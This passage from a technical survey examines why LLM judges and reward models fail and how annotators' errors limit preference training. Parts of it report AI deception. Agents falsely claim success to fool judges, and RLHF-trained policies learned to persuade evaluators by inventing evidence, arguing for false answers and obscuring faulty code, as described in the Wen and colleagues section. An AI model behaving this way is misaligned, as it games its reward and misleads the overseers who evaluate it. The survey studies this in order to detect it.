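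The table gives the agreement between judge and experts as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It separates the questions that the judge answered correctly itself from those it got wrong.

| Judge | Got it right: no reference | Got it right: expert reference | Got it wrong: no reference | Got it wrong: expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
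| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Questions that a judge gets wrong may also be harder to judge for other reasons, so the drop from the first column to the third proves little by itself. The rise from the third column to the fourth is better evidence, because the questions and answers stay the same and only the reference is new. This rise probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because the people marking the answers had the same reference, which would bring their marks closer to those of a judge using it.

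The reference answer has to be correct. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference on questions it had got wrong, its agreement with the experts fell from 0.30 to 0.16. Krumdick and colleagues also found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written reference answers supplied with the existing test were wrong or badly reasoned.

These judges are now old, and newer models can solve many more of the questions. Newer judges should therefore become unreliable only on harder questions, but the 2026 results from Chen and colleagues suggest that this still happens when a question is beyond the judge's ability.

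#### How closely judging follows solving

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both solvers and judges on 4,444 problems, measuring a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it in 64 attempts each. On harder problems, judges rejected more of the correct answers, but their ability to catch wrong answers showed no consistent trend. A common reason for the wrongful rejections was a mistake in the judge's own solution, which appeared in 39.1% of them on hard problems. In the other 61%, either the rejection had a different cause or the judge's mistake didn't show in its written reasoning.

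Better solvers were generally better judges, but the link depended on difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved almost linearly with solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, where only 10% to 30% of attempts succeeded, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%. On hard problems in the other subjects, better solvers were hardly any better at judging. Even the best of these models may have solved too few hard problems for their advantage to matter. A somewhat stronger judge therefore may not do better on the hardest tasks.

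Proofs are a partial exception. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small models came within about 10% of the best models' balanced accuracy at checking proofs. Prompts aimed at the small models' typical mistakes raised Qwen3.5-35B to the level of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the small models evidently had mathematical ability that ordinary prompts didn't bring out. A proof also shows its steps, and a judge can check a step without finding the whole proof, which is why Chen and colleagues exclude such cases from their model.

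#### Limits of the reference test

To apply the test, the developer has the judge answer each question, compares its judging accuracy on the questions it answered correctly and incorrectly, and then repeats the judging with a verified reference answer. A large gain on the questions it answered incorrectly suggests that it misjudged responses because it could not solve those questions. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because the judge may be ignoring the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes judges that often disregarded an altered reference when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. The developer can check whether a judge follows references by supplying a few altered ones.

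The judge may also lack source material, such as the document that an answer summarises. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) varied what three judges saw on seven public tests. What the judges saw mattered more than which judge was used, even though their prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. A reference helped on questions with a single answer. On news summaries, showing the judge the article helped, but adding a correct reference summary undid most of that benefit. The reference test therefore suits tasks with one right answer, and before running it the developer should check that the judge has all the material the task depends on.

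### The judge relies on surface signs

Length, confidence and polish often accompany correctness and are easier to detect. A judge trained on human choices learns whatever signs influenced those choices. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten models on Anthropic's public comparisons, and none reached an AUROC of 0.74 from the text alone. When the researchers added the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it refused the request, and its similarity to the prompt, the best model reached 0.84.

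Simple features therefore predicted annotators' choices fairly well. That isn't always a fault, since toxicity is a fair reason to reject an answer. But a judge can become more dependent on these features while getting better at predicting what annotators choose.

Zhou and colleagues found that mistakes were much harder to catch when a stronger model made them. As the judge, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weaker models tended to contradict themselves or make other visible slips, while stronger ones carried an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. The judge seems to have been catching visible slips more than faulty reasoning. This is a problem for training because, as a policy improves, its remaining wrong answers will contain fewer visible slips.

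An agent's claim of success can mislead the judge. A judge that relies on the agent's closing statement will accept failed runs like the deceptive ones Sun and colleagues collected.

The best check is to edit an answer so that only the suspected sign changes. The developer can pad the answer without adding information, make its tone more or less confident, or delete the agent's closing claim. The judge's verdict should stay the same.

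A second judge is a poor check for this problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges agreed with one another more often than with the correct labels on all seven of its tests that used graded scores. If two judges were each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and made independent mistakes, they would agree on only 68%, so agreement above 80% means that they share many mistakes or that the labels are wrong. More reasoning effort changed each judge's overall accuracy by at most half a point.

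### The policy has moved away from the training data

A reward model learns from answers that earlier policies wrote. As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score answers unlike any in its data, and Touvron and colleagues warned that its accuracy can then fall quickly. Meta collected comparisons every week and, before each round of training, gathered new ones using the latest models.

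To detect such a shift, the developer has the old and new policies answer the same prompts and labels both sets by the same standard. If the judge is less accurate on the new answers, they may be unfamiliar to it, or the new policy's mistakes may be subtler. The judges in *Variation in Verification* were general-purpose models with no special training on any one model's answers, and their error detection still fell sharply when the answers came from a stronger model. Adding a small set of comparisons from the new policy to the judge's training data helps separate the two explanations. If accuracy recovers, the judge probably lacked examples of such answers, and if it doesn't, the mistakes are probably harder to detect.

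A judge doesn't always become less reliable when the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* adjusted its judge's scores using answers from four other models, then used the judge to train a new policy. Over 25,600 answers from that policy, the average score stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true share of correct answers and didn't drift during training. The judge's scores became much less reliable on harder problems.

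### Correct answers are rare

On very hard tasks, most of the answers a judge accepts may be wrong even if the judge is no worse than before. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers.

| Correct answers in 1,000 | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 100 | 82% |
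| 50 | 45 | 190 | 19% |

The judge's balanced accuracy is 85% in both rows, so it doesn't reflect the drop in the last column. When one answer in twenty is correct, the judge would have to accept only about 1% of wrong answers, instead of 20%, to bring the last column back to 82%.

Best-of-N also gets harder when correct answers are rare. If the judge ranks the only correct answer in a group of eight above any given wrong answer 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it ranks the correct answer first only 48% of the time. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the judge ranked the only correct answer in a group of eight first 59.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

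One can check this by measuring how often the judge accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones at each level of difficulty. If both rates hold steady while the share of accepted answers that are correct falls, the fall is due to correct answers being rarer. The rates often change too, because judges recognise a smaller share of correct answers on hard problems. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both rates in its estimates of model performance and lets them differ between parts of a test, because a single pair of rates can mislead when the judge is better on some parts than on others.

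### Ranking and calibration can fail separately

A judge that reports probabilities can also be poorly calibrated. Its scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking. If 17% of answers are correct, a judge that scores every answer at 0.17 is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* describes the opposite failure, in which calibration became poor while ranking stayed good.

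The judge in that project is a 26-billion-parameter language model with an added component that returns probabilities for a fixed set of options. It reads a problem and an answer and estimates the chance that the final answer is correct, without access to the solution and without writing any reasoning. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. They then fitted a two-parameter correction to 1,024 labelled answers and left it unchanged during training.

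They used the judge to train Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, on 5,584 mathematics problems. In a second experiment, they trained it only on the 1,758 problems it had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The table shows its accuracy on the MATH500 test after 100 training steps on the full set and after 50 steps on the hard problems.

| Source of the reward | Full set | Hard problems only |
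|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Random scores | 72.8% | – |
| Ordinary language model as judge | 75.5% | – |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 74.1% |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 75.3% |
| Answer key plus credit for correct steps | – | 75.7% |

On the full set, the calibrated judge did as well as the answer key. Random scores produced almost no gain, so the improvement came from the information in the judge's scores. Average answer length grew from 837 tokens to 1,056 with the judge and 1,049 with the answer key, so answers probably grew because longer reasoning was useful, not because the judge favoured length.

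#### What went wrong on the hard problems

The judge's AUROC fell from 0.956 on the full set to 0.89 on the hard problems, where the judge still scored a correct answer above a wrong one 89% of the time. The 0.89 may slightly overstate how well the judge separates correct answers from wrong ones on a given problem, because it pools answers to different problems, some easier than others.

The probabilities were much less trustworthy, averaging 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct. Much of this is probably because 36% of the answers in the calibration data were correct. If correct answers looked the same to the judge in both sets, and so did wrong ones, a score of 0.50 that was accurate on the calibration data would correspond to about a 0.27 chance of being correct on the hard problems. The same effect could also explain why the judge's scores were slightly too low on the full set,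 where the policy was right far more often.

With a cut-off of 0.5, the judge accepted 65% of the correct answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones. Because correct answers were rare, somewhat less than 60% of the answers it accepted were correct. If half of all the answers had been correct, the same acceptance rates would have raised that share to about 87%.

How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. Scores that are all too high by the same amount do no harm in best-of-N, or in the reinforcement learning method used in these experiments, which cancels the error by subtracting the average score of a group of answers to the same problem. But accepting every answer above a fixed score requires accurate probabilities.

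#### Adding credit for correct steps

An answer key gives no guidance when every attempt at a problem fails, because all the attempts score zero. The starting model failed all eight attempts on 823 of the problems. To distinguish better failures from worse ones, the researchers asked the judge where the first mistake occurred. They defined progress as the expected share of steps before that mistake, and combined it with the answer key:

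$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer is correct} \\ 0.5 \times \text{progress} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the judge is certain that a ten-step solution first goes wrong at step 7, progress is 0.6 and the reward is 0.3. To test whether the judge found real mistakes, the researchers had the policy restart 800 failed solutions. The policy reached the right answer 13.3% of the time from just before the step the judge had flagged, and 6.9% of the time from just after it. For steps picked at random, the rates were 9.1% and 9.7%.

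The version without an answer key replaced the correct-or-wrong check with the judge's probability $r$ that the answer was correct, giving a reward of $r + (1-r) \times 0.5 \times \text{progress}$. Correct answers then earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than the answer key's 1 and 0. The judge's overconfidence, which the researchers blamed, explains only part of this. Failed attempts had an average progress of 0.51, so wrong answers would earn about 0.26 on average even if the judge were certain they were wrong.

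The combined reward gave the best result on the hard problems, but it beat the answer key alone by 0.4 points, with a 95% interval from −1.3 to +2.1. The judge-only version scored 1.2 points below the answer key, which was also within the margin of error. Each result comes from a single training run with one small policy on mathematics. The evidence that the probabilities were too high is much stronger than the evidence that this made the policy worse. The researchers suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled hard answers, which they haven't yet tried.

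### Matching symptoms to causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are concentrated where annotators disagree | The answers are close in quality | Score only the pairs on which several annotators agree |
| Accuracy is lower on good pairs than on equally close mediocre ones | The judge lacks ability or examples of good answers | Try a larger judge, then a training set with more good answers |
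| The judge fails on questions it can't answer itself | It can't solve the problem | Add a verified reference answer |
| Padding or a confident claim changes the verdict | The judge relies on surface signs | Edit only that sign and judge again |
| Accuracy falls on a new policy's answers to the same prompts | The answers are unfamiliar, or their mistakes are subtler | Add some new comparisons and see whether accuracy recovers |
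| Most accepted answers are wrong, but both acceptance rates are steady | Correct answers are rare | Measure both rates at each level of difficulty |
| Correct answers rank higher, but the probabilities are too high | Calibration has failed | Compare the average score with the share correct on hard tasks |

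## Whether the annotators' judgement limits what can be learned

A judge can also fail because its annotators picked the wrong answers. If their mistakes set a firm limit, a developer who buys more comparisons on hard tasks gets more of the same mistakes. The limit could apply to the accuracy a developer can measure, to the judge itself, or to the policy trained on its scores, and the evidence differs for each.

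### How often annotators are right

Without an answer key, researchers have to estimate annotators' reliability from agreement rates. Stiennon and colleagues measured rates of 73% and 77% for summaries. The rate was 63% in the project by Bai and colleagues, whose annotators could raise any topic with the model.

Accuracy is usually higher than agreement, because two people disagree whenever just one of them is wrong. Suppose each person picks the better answer with probability $q$ and their mistakes are independent. The earlier formula for the agreement rate, $a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$, then gives

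$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{2a-1}\right)$$

Agreement of 73% implies that each annotator is right with probability $q \approx 0.84$, so a perfect judge would score about 84% against single labels. An imperfect judge that is right with probability $j$ matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured score is $jq + (1-j)(1-q)$. Solving for $j$ gives the judge's real accuracy.

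| Agreement between two people | Each person's accuracy, and a perfect judge's score | Real accuracy of a judge that scores 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 75% | 89% |
| 73% | 84% | 79% |
| 77% | 87% | 77% |

The last column is correct only if the judge's mistakes are independent of the annotators' mistakes. A judge that learned from these annotators probably shares some of their mistakes. If so, its real accuracy is lower than the table shows.

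The formula also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If annotators always agreed on 46% of pairs and tossed a coin on the rest, they would agree 73% of the time overall, and no judge could match a single annotator more than 73% of the time. So when annotators agree 73% of the time, a judge's best possible score is between 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs.

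In the summary project, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs, which came from a single trained policy, and on about 80% of the easiest. When they discussed the pairs, agreement rose to about 95%. The formula for converting agreement into accuracy doesn't apply to the 95% figure, because people who confer no longer make independent mistakes. They may have corrected each other, or one may have talked the other into an error.

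### Random and systematic error

Combining labels removes random errors. If five annotators are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 84% of the time, and a majority of 51 such annotators is right more than 99% of the time. But if most people misjudge a certain kind of pair, extra labels make the wrong answer look more certain. When each annotator is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right 32% of the time and the majority of 51 about 7%.

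A judge can benefit from this cancellation even if every pair has only one label, because it learns from many similar pairs. It can still learn which answer is better when the labels contain random errors, but it needs more comparisons. Systematic errors prevent it from learning this unless it has some other source of information.

Stiennon and colleagues provide a small test of whether annotators' errors are mostly random or shared. Their annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. A single annotator also agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common choice of three annotators agreed with them 77% of the time. If the annotators' errors were independent, that figure would have been about 78%, so their individual mistakes on summaries seem to have been largely random. However, the test can't detect mistakes the annotators shared with the researchers, who had trained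 them to judge as the researchers did.

Shared mistakes seem much more common in programming. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave ten students of computer science or electronic engineering ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The students could run the program and write their own tests. Their verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the full test results. If their mistakes had been independent, two students' verdicts would have correlated at about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49).

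The students probably agreed because they all checked the same things. They wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, with simple inputs. Whether a program passed the two easiest tests predicted a student's verdict nearly as well as another student's verdict did, with a correlation of 0.59. A vote among these students would approve many programs that fail on large or unusual inputs, so high agreement between experts is weak evidence that they are right.

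Systematic annotator error also distorts the test of a judge, so a developer who picks the judge that agrees most with people can pick the worse one. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time on 90% of the pairs and 30% of the time on the other 10%. A judge that learns the majority's choice on every pair is right on 90% of pairs and matches a fresh human label 79% of the time. A perfect judge matches only 75% of the time, because it disagrees with most annotators on the pairs they usually get wrong.

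### Whether a label can be wrong at all

So far, "wrong" has meant wrong by a standard outside the annotator. Whether such a standard exists depends on why the developer asked for the annotator's judgement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may stand in for the developers and try to choose as the developers would. They may give evidence, either about a fact or about what their community thinks. Or they may have the authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how the model should behave.

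An annotator who stands in for the developers is wrong when the developers would have chosen differently, and the developers can overrule the label. An annotator who gives evidence about a fact can be wrong about the fact, and majority voting makes sense here for the reasons above. When developers want to know what a community thinks, a 60–40 split is the finding, and keeping only the majority's choice loses information. Annotators with authority aren't estimating anything, so a limit on their accuracy has no clear meaning. The argument about a ceiling is therefore mainly about facts, such as whether a proof is valid or a program works. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions so that each can be handled in the way that suits it.

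People may also not hold the preferences they report. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public datasets for cases where the same person had rated the same or very similar material more than once, on a scale up to 100. In one dataset, 136 of 683 such pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the other dataset, the researchers identified three pairs of prompts that had the same meaning but different wording, and 16.7% of annotators' ratings within those pairs differed by more than 30 points.

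An annotator who has no opinion about a greeting but rates it anyway adds random error, which cancels out. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that much of annotators' inconsistency is systematic and doesn't cancel out. In the dataset on harmful requests, the less consistent half of the annotators rated the requests 13 points less harmful on average. Leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

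This may overstate the problem. Annotators who rate nearly every request close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters would look consistent even if they were no more thoughtful than others. The study also used ratings, and people may find it easier to compare two answers than to rate one on a scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the workers who agreed least with others didn't help.

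### The argument for a ceiling

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, state the argument in its boldest form. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. People reward an action according to how good it looks to them in advance.
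2. The model learns to do whatever earns the most reward.
3. Some actions are better than people can recognise in advance.
4. The model therefore has no incentive to find those actions, however long it trains.

Silver and Sutton conclude that human prejudgement usually leads to "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance. Silver repeated the broader view that dependence on human data limits language models in an April 2026 WIRED interview, according to the newsletter essay *The Shape of the Ask*.

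Silver and Sutton's argument is about when people judge. They accept someone eating a cake and reporting whether it was tasty, but object to an expert rating the recipe without baking it. Their chapter offers no experiment that measures the ceiling, and the third step of the argument assumes more than it appears to. If raters' errors are random, with some rating a good strategy too high and others too low, a judge can still learn from a slight majority in its favour. The ceiling arises only if raters systematically undervalue the strategy.

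*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives a testable version of the problem. A strong model, the student, is trained to predict a weak supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. With unlimited data it should learn to predict them perfectly, which would make it exactly as accurate as the supervisor. More labels then make the student less accurate, because they bring it closer to the supervisor.

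This conclusion only partly applies to people. A supervisor model that always gives the same label to the same pair makes only systematic mistakes, but people's labels vary. A model that perfectly imitates many annotators predicts how they would split on each pair, so picking the likelier choice gives the majority's answer. That answer can be far more accurate than any one annotator's, as the 70% and 84% above show.

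#### How far a student can depart from its supervisor

A student can be more accurate than its supervisor only if the two sometimes disagree. When they disagree on a pair with one right answer, either the student or the supervisor is right. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of pairs and the student disagrees with it on 12%. The student can then be right on at most 82% of pairs, if it is right in every disagreement. If it is right in two-thirds of the disagreements, it gains 8 points and loses 4, which brings it to 74%.

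Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a more general form of this. Let $E$ be a model's error, measured as the KL divergence between the truth and its predictions, and let $D$ be the divergence between the supervisor's predictions and the student's. Then

$$\left|E_{\text{student}} - E_{\text{supervisor}}\right| \le C\sqrt{D}$$

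where $C$ is a constant. Training pushes $D$ towards zero, so it also shrinks the largest possible improvement. The bound works in both directions, which means that disagreement also leaves room for the student to be worse. Yao and colleagues draw the practical conclusion that developers should choose the best supervisor they can and avoid training the student too hard on its labels.

### What happened when weak models supervised strong ones

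Burns and colleagues tested the argument with models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same larger model on correct labels. The performance gap recovered is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{supervisor}}$$

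If the supervisor scored 60%, the student 62% and the strong model with correct labels 80%, the student would have recovered 10% of the gap.

On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. The "correct" labels for these comparisons were human choices, which contain errors. Random errors in the test labels can't explain the low figure, because they shrink the recovered part and the whole gap in the same proportion.

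The students also overfitted to the supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that point requires correct labels.

These results are a poor guide to the exact size of the effect with human annotators. Burns and colleagues point to two differences from their experiments that could make the real problem harder. Because language models learn from human text, they may copy human mistakes more easily than those of a small model. Their training text also already contains human-level work on the tasks tested, which may make good performance unusually easy to draw out.

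#### A newer test on unfamiliar data

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, repeated the reward-model experiment with newer public models and six datasets of comparisons, three on helpfulness and three on harmlessness. They used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to supervise a Llama model with 8 billion, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion to supervise a Qwen model with 8 billion. They trained each student (the larger model) on one dataset, then tested it on that dataset and the other two in the same category.

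Students often beat their supervisors on data from their training source, but the advantage was unreliable on other data. A Qwen student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons beat its supervisor by 1.5 percentage points on held-out pairs from the same source and by 0.5 points on a different harmlessness dataset. In another case, the student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap on data from its training source, but transfer to Anthropic's data was slightly negative.

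A figure above 1,500% shows how unstable this measure is. If the supervisor scores 80.0% and the strong model with correct labels scores 80.1%, a student that scores 81.5% has recovered 1,500% of the gap. When the gap is this small, the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor is more informative.

Le and colleagues suspected that training on weak labels was overwriting useful knowledge from the student's earlier training, so they added a penalty for changing the model's internal representation of an answer too much. For students trained on the UltraFeedback dataset, this raised the advantage over the supervisor on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons from 0.6 to 4.4 points. But one Qwen student still scored 2.6 points below its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset. Even so, the improvement supports the idea that a strong model starts with knowledge that can correct some bad labels,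 and that training on those labels can erode that knowledge.

### Judging can be easier than writing

People can often recognise an answer they couldn't have written. In Stiennon and colleagues' work, annotators preferred the best policy's summaries to the human-written reference summaries about 65% of the time, after adjusting for length. In Bai and colleagues' work, annotators preferred the trained model's answers to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. Training on human preferences is therefore not limited by the quality of human writing.

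The summary result is less impressive than it sounds because the human references were weak. The Reddit users who had posted the stories wrote these references as a courtesy to readers, and annotators gave only 23% of them full marks for overall quality, compared with 45% of the policy's summaries. More importantly, annotators chose the winner in both projects, so the results show that a policy can write answers people prefer to human ones, but can't show that it writes answers that are better in ways people can't recognise, which is the possibility Silver and Sutton deny.

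Judging can also be hard. Wen and colleagues also gave evaluators three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and a model argued for the answer it had chosen. Before the model had any reinforcement learning, the evaluators were wrong on more than 40% of the questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

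### A judge can be more accurate than its annotators

The choices of Bai and colleagues' largest judge matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the annotators' did, although the judge was trained only on the annotators' judgements. The simplest explanation is that the annotators' random errors cancelled out in training. The same judge scored 86% on a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, on which another laboratory had reported a mean human score of 75%. This second comparison is looser because the people who scored 75% were not the annotators whose judgements trained the judge.

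Among the judge's remaining failures on that test, the three answers it misjudged most confidently all sounded thorough but were subtly misleading, like the one on American elections. These failures suggest that annotators' errors stop cancelling out when the annotators share the same habits. Adding more annotators with those habits would not have corrected the judge's mistakes.

A learned judge can also exaggerate a human bias. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries, then tested whether their reward models and a separate group of people preferred the edited versions. The larger reward model did so 82.8% of the time, almost as often as the people, at 84.1%. When the edit made the summary shorter, people still preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. Annotators mildly preferred longer summaries, and the reward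 model learned a stronger preference for them. A learned judge can therefore be either more or less accurate than its annotators.

Knowledge from before the preference training helps too. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller students, even though they had more capacity to copy them. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, training the student to favour its own confident answers raised the share of the performance gap recovered on standard language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. They report no comparable success for reward models, where students fell far short of recovering the full gap. Earlier training may teach a model more about whether a sentence is positive or negative than about which answer an annotator would prefer.

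### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

A policy can learn from comparisons even when it could already write better answers than either of the two shown. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* with the deliberately trivial goal of using as many bold headings as possible. Their starting model used 5.9 per answer. They trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

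| Training | Bold headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate the examples brought it down towards their level. When it was trained on comparisons instead, the pairs showed which direction was better but contained no information about when to stop, so the model went far past anything in the data or anything sensible, turning nearly every word into a heading.

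The effect on general ability was much smaller. Geng and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to prefer its own answers to those of a Llama model with 3 billion. The larger model's average score over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it on the same pairs with the preference reversed lowered it to 63.2.

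A larger experiment started with Tülu 3, a published recipe that used large models to write answers and GPT-4o to grade them, which cost about $10,000 for the grading. The experiment replaced this data with answers from a 3-billion-parameter model, each paired with a worse answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The resulting policy matched the original recipe's average score on 11 benchmarks.

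Geng and colleagues didn't have annotators compare these answers; they assumed that the larger model's answer was better, which was true on average but not in every pair. They also proved, for a simple statistical model, that the difference between two poor teachers can point in the right direction even when each teacher alone is misleading. Answers therefore don't have to be excellent for people's comparisons to be useful. But the order has to be right more often than not, and the reversed pairs in both experiments made the policy worse. If annotators systematically prefer the weaker answer, the method will make the policy worse as readily as it would otherwise improve it.

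A developer could therefore work around annotators' limits by having them compare simpler answers that they can rank reliably, in the hope that the policy applies what it learns to harder ones. The experiments used pairs ordered by model size, so they don't show how well this works with human choices.

### Training can make people worse at judging

The replies so far treat annotators' accuracy as fixed, but Wen and colleagues found that it can fall as the policy trains. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using rewards meant to resemble human approval. Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which.

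| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors before | Evaluators' errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judge trained on human verdicts for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, judge trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The policies' real accuracy barely changed. In programming, evaluators' approvals and errors rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all of their additional errors must have come from accepting faulty programs. On questions with the task-specific judge, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

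The policies had learned to persuade. They selected evidence from the passage or invented it, and they built consistent arguments for false answers. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Wen and colleagues had not instructed the policies to do any of this; the policies learned it because it earned reward.

The conditions favoured the effect. The models were small and are now old, the evaluators had little time, and the programming reward was designed to copy people's shallowest checks. Evaluators with more time or better tools would catch more mistakes, so we shouldn't assume increases of the same size in today's systems. Zhou and colleagues found that judges miss far more of the mistakes made by stronger models, which suggests that the difficulty isn't limited to small models or hurried people.

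When a judge has to score unfamiliar text, developers usually collect new human comparisons of the latest policy's answers. If training has made those answers more persuasive, the new comparisons will contain more systematic errors than the old ones, and the updated judge will learn those errors.

### Which limit remains

The limit on the measured score comes from errors in the test labels. If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, even a perfect judge can't score above 84% against single labels. Against the majority of five annotators who are each right 84% of the time, it could score about 97% if their errors are independent. A developer whose judge appears to have stopped improving should therefore have several annotators relabel the test pairs before concluding that the judge can't learn more.

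A learned judge can be better than any one of its annotators on pairs where most of them would choose correctly, so the claim that it can't be better than its annotators is false as a general rule. The claim holds up best on the kinds of pairs that most annotators get wrong. A strong model's prior knowledge can correct some of those errors, but in Burns and colleagues' reward-model experiments it corrected few, and further training on the same labels undid part of the correction.

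The policy can write better answers than its annotators can, and better ones than any in its training pairs. But training on their preferences doesn't reliably favour answers whose merits they don't see, and where they prefer a persuasive mistake, it favours the mistake. Silver and Sutton's ceiling therefore applies to some parts of a task, but not to everything a policy can learn from people. Rewards that a program can check are one way to get past it.

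Before buying more labels, a developer can test whether annotators' errors are mostly random or shared. Five annotators independently label a few hundred pairs with checkable answers, as close as possible to the intended task, without seeing the solutions. If individuals are right 70% of the time and the majority about 84%, the errors are mostly random and more comparisons should help. If the majority is hardly better than individuals, the developer can check how often all five chose the wrong answer. Annotators who were guessing would all be wrong on about 3% of the pairs they guessed on. A much higher share means they are making the same mistake and need more time, better tools or different expertise before they label anything else.

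## Estimating how many more comparisons the next gain needs

When more comparisons improve a judge's accuracy, each further point usually takes more comparisons than the last. A developer can estimate how many the next point will take from a learning curve, which plots the judge's accuracy against the number of comparisons it was trained on.

### Drawing the learning curve

The developer shuffles the existing comparisons once and takes subsets that double in size, such as the first 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000. Each subset contains the smaller ones, so luck in which pairs were drawn accounts for less of the difference between sizes. The shuffle should keep comparisons of answers to the same prompt together, and the test prompts should not appear in the training data. The developer then trains a new judge on each subset and tests every judge on the same pairs, with enough pairs to detect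 a one-point difference.

The subsets should grow in the same way the developer plans to buy more comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) added all of one annotator's comparisons at a time, because drawing single comparisons at random can leave an annotator with only one or two. This also suits a developer who plans to hire new annotators, since it shows what their labels would contribute.

Accuracy also varies between training runs on the same data. Stiennon and colleagues found that the order of the data and the random starting values of the final layer affected their reward models, so they trained three to ten copies and kept the best. The average accuracy of several copies is a better measure for a learning curve, because the best of ten runs overstates typical accuracy.

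Anthropic trained its 2022 judges on each comparison once, at a fixed learning rate (the size of the adjustment at each training step), so each judge's accuracy during a single run served as a learning curve. Many training recipes lower the learning rate during the run. Accuracy partway through such a run understates what a complete run on that much data would achieve, so a learning curve requires a separate run for each subset of the data.

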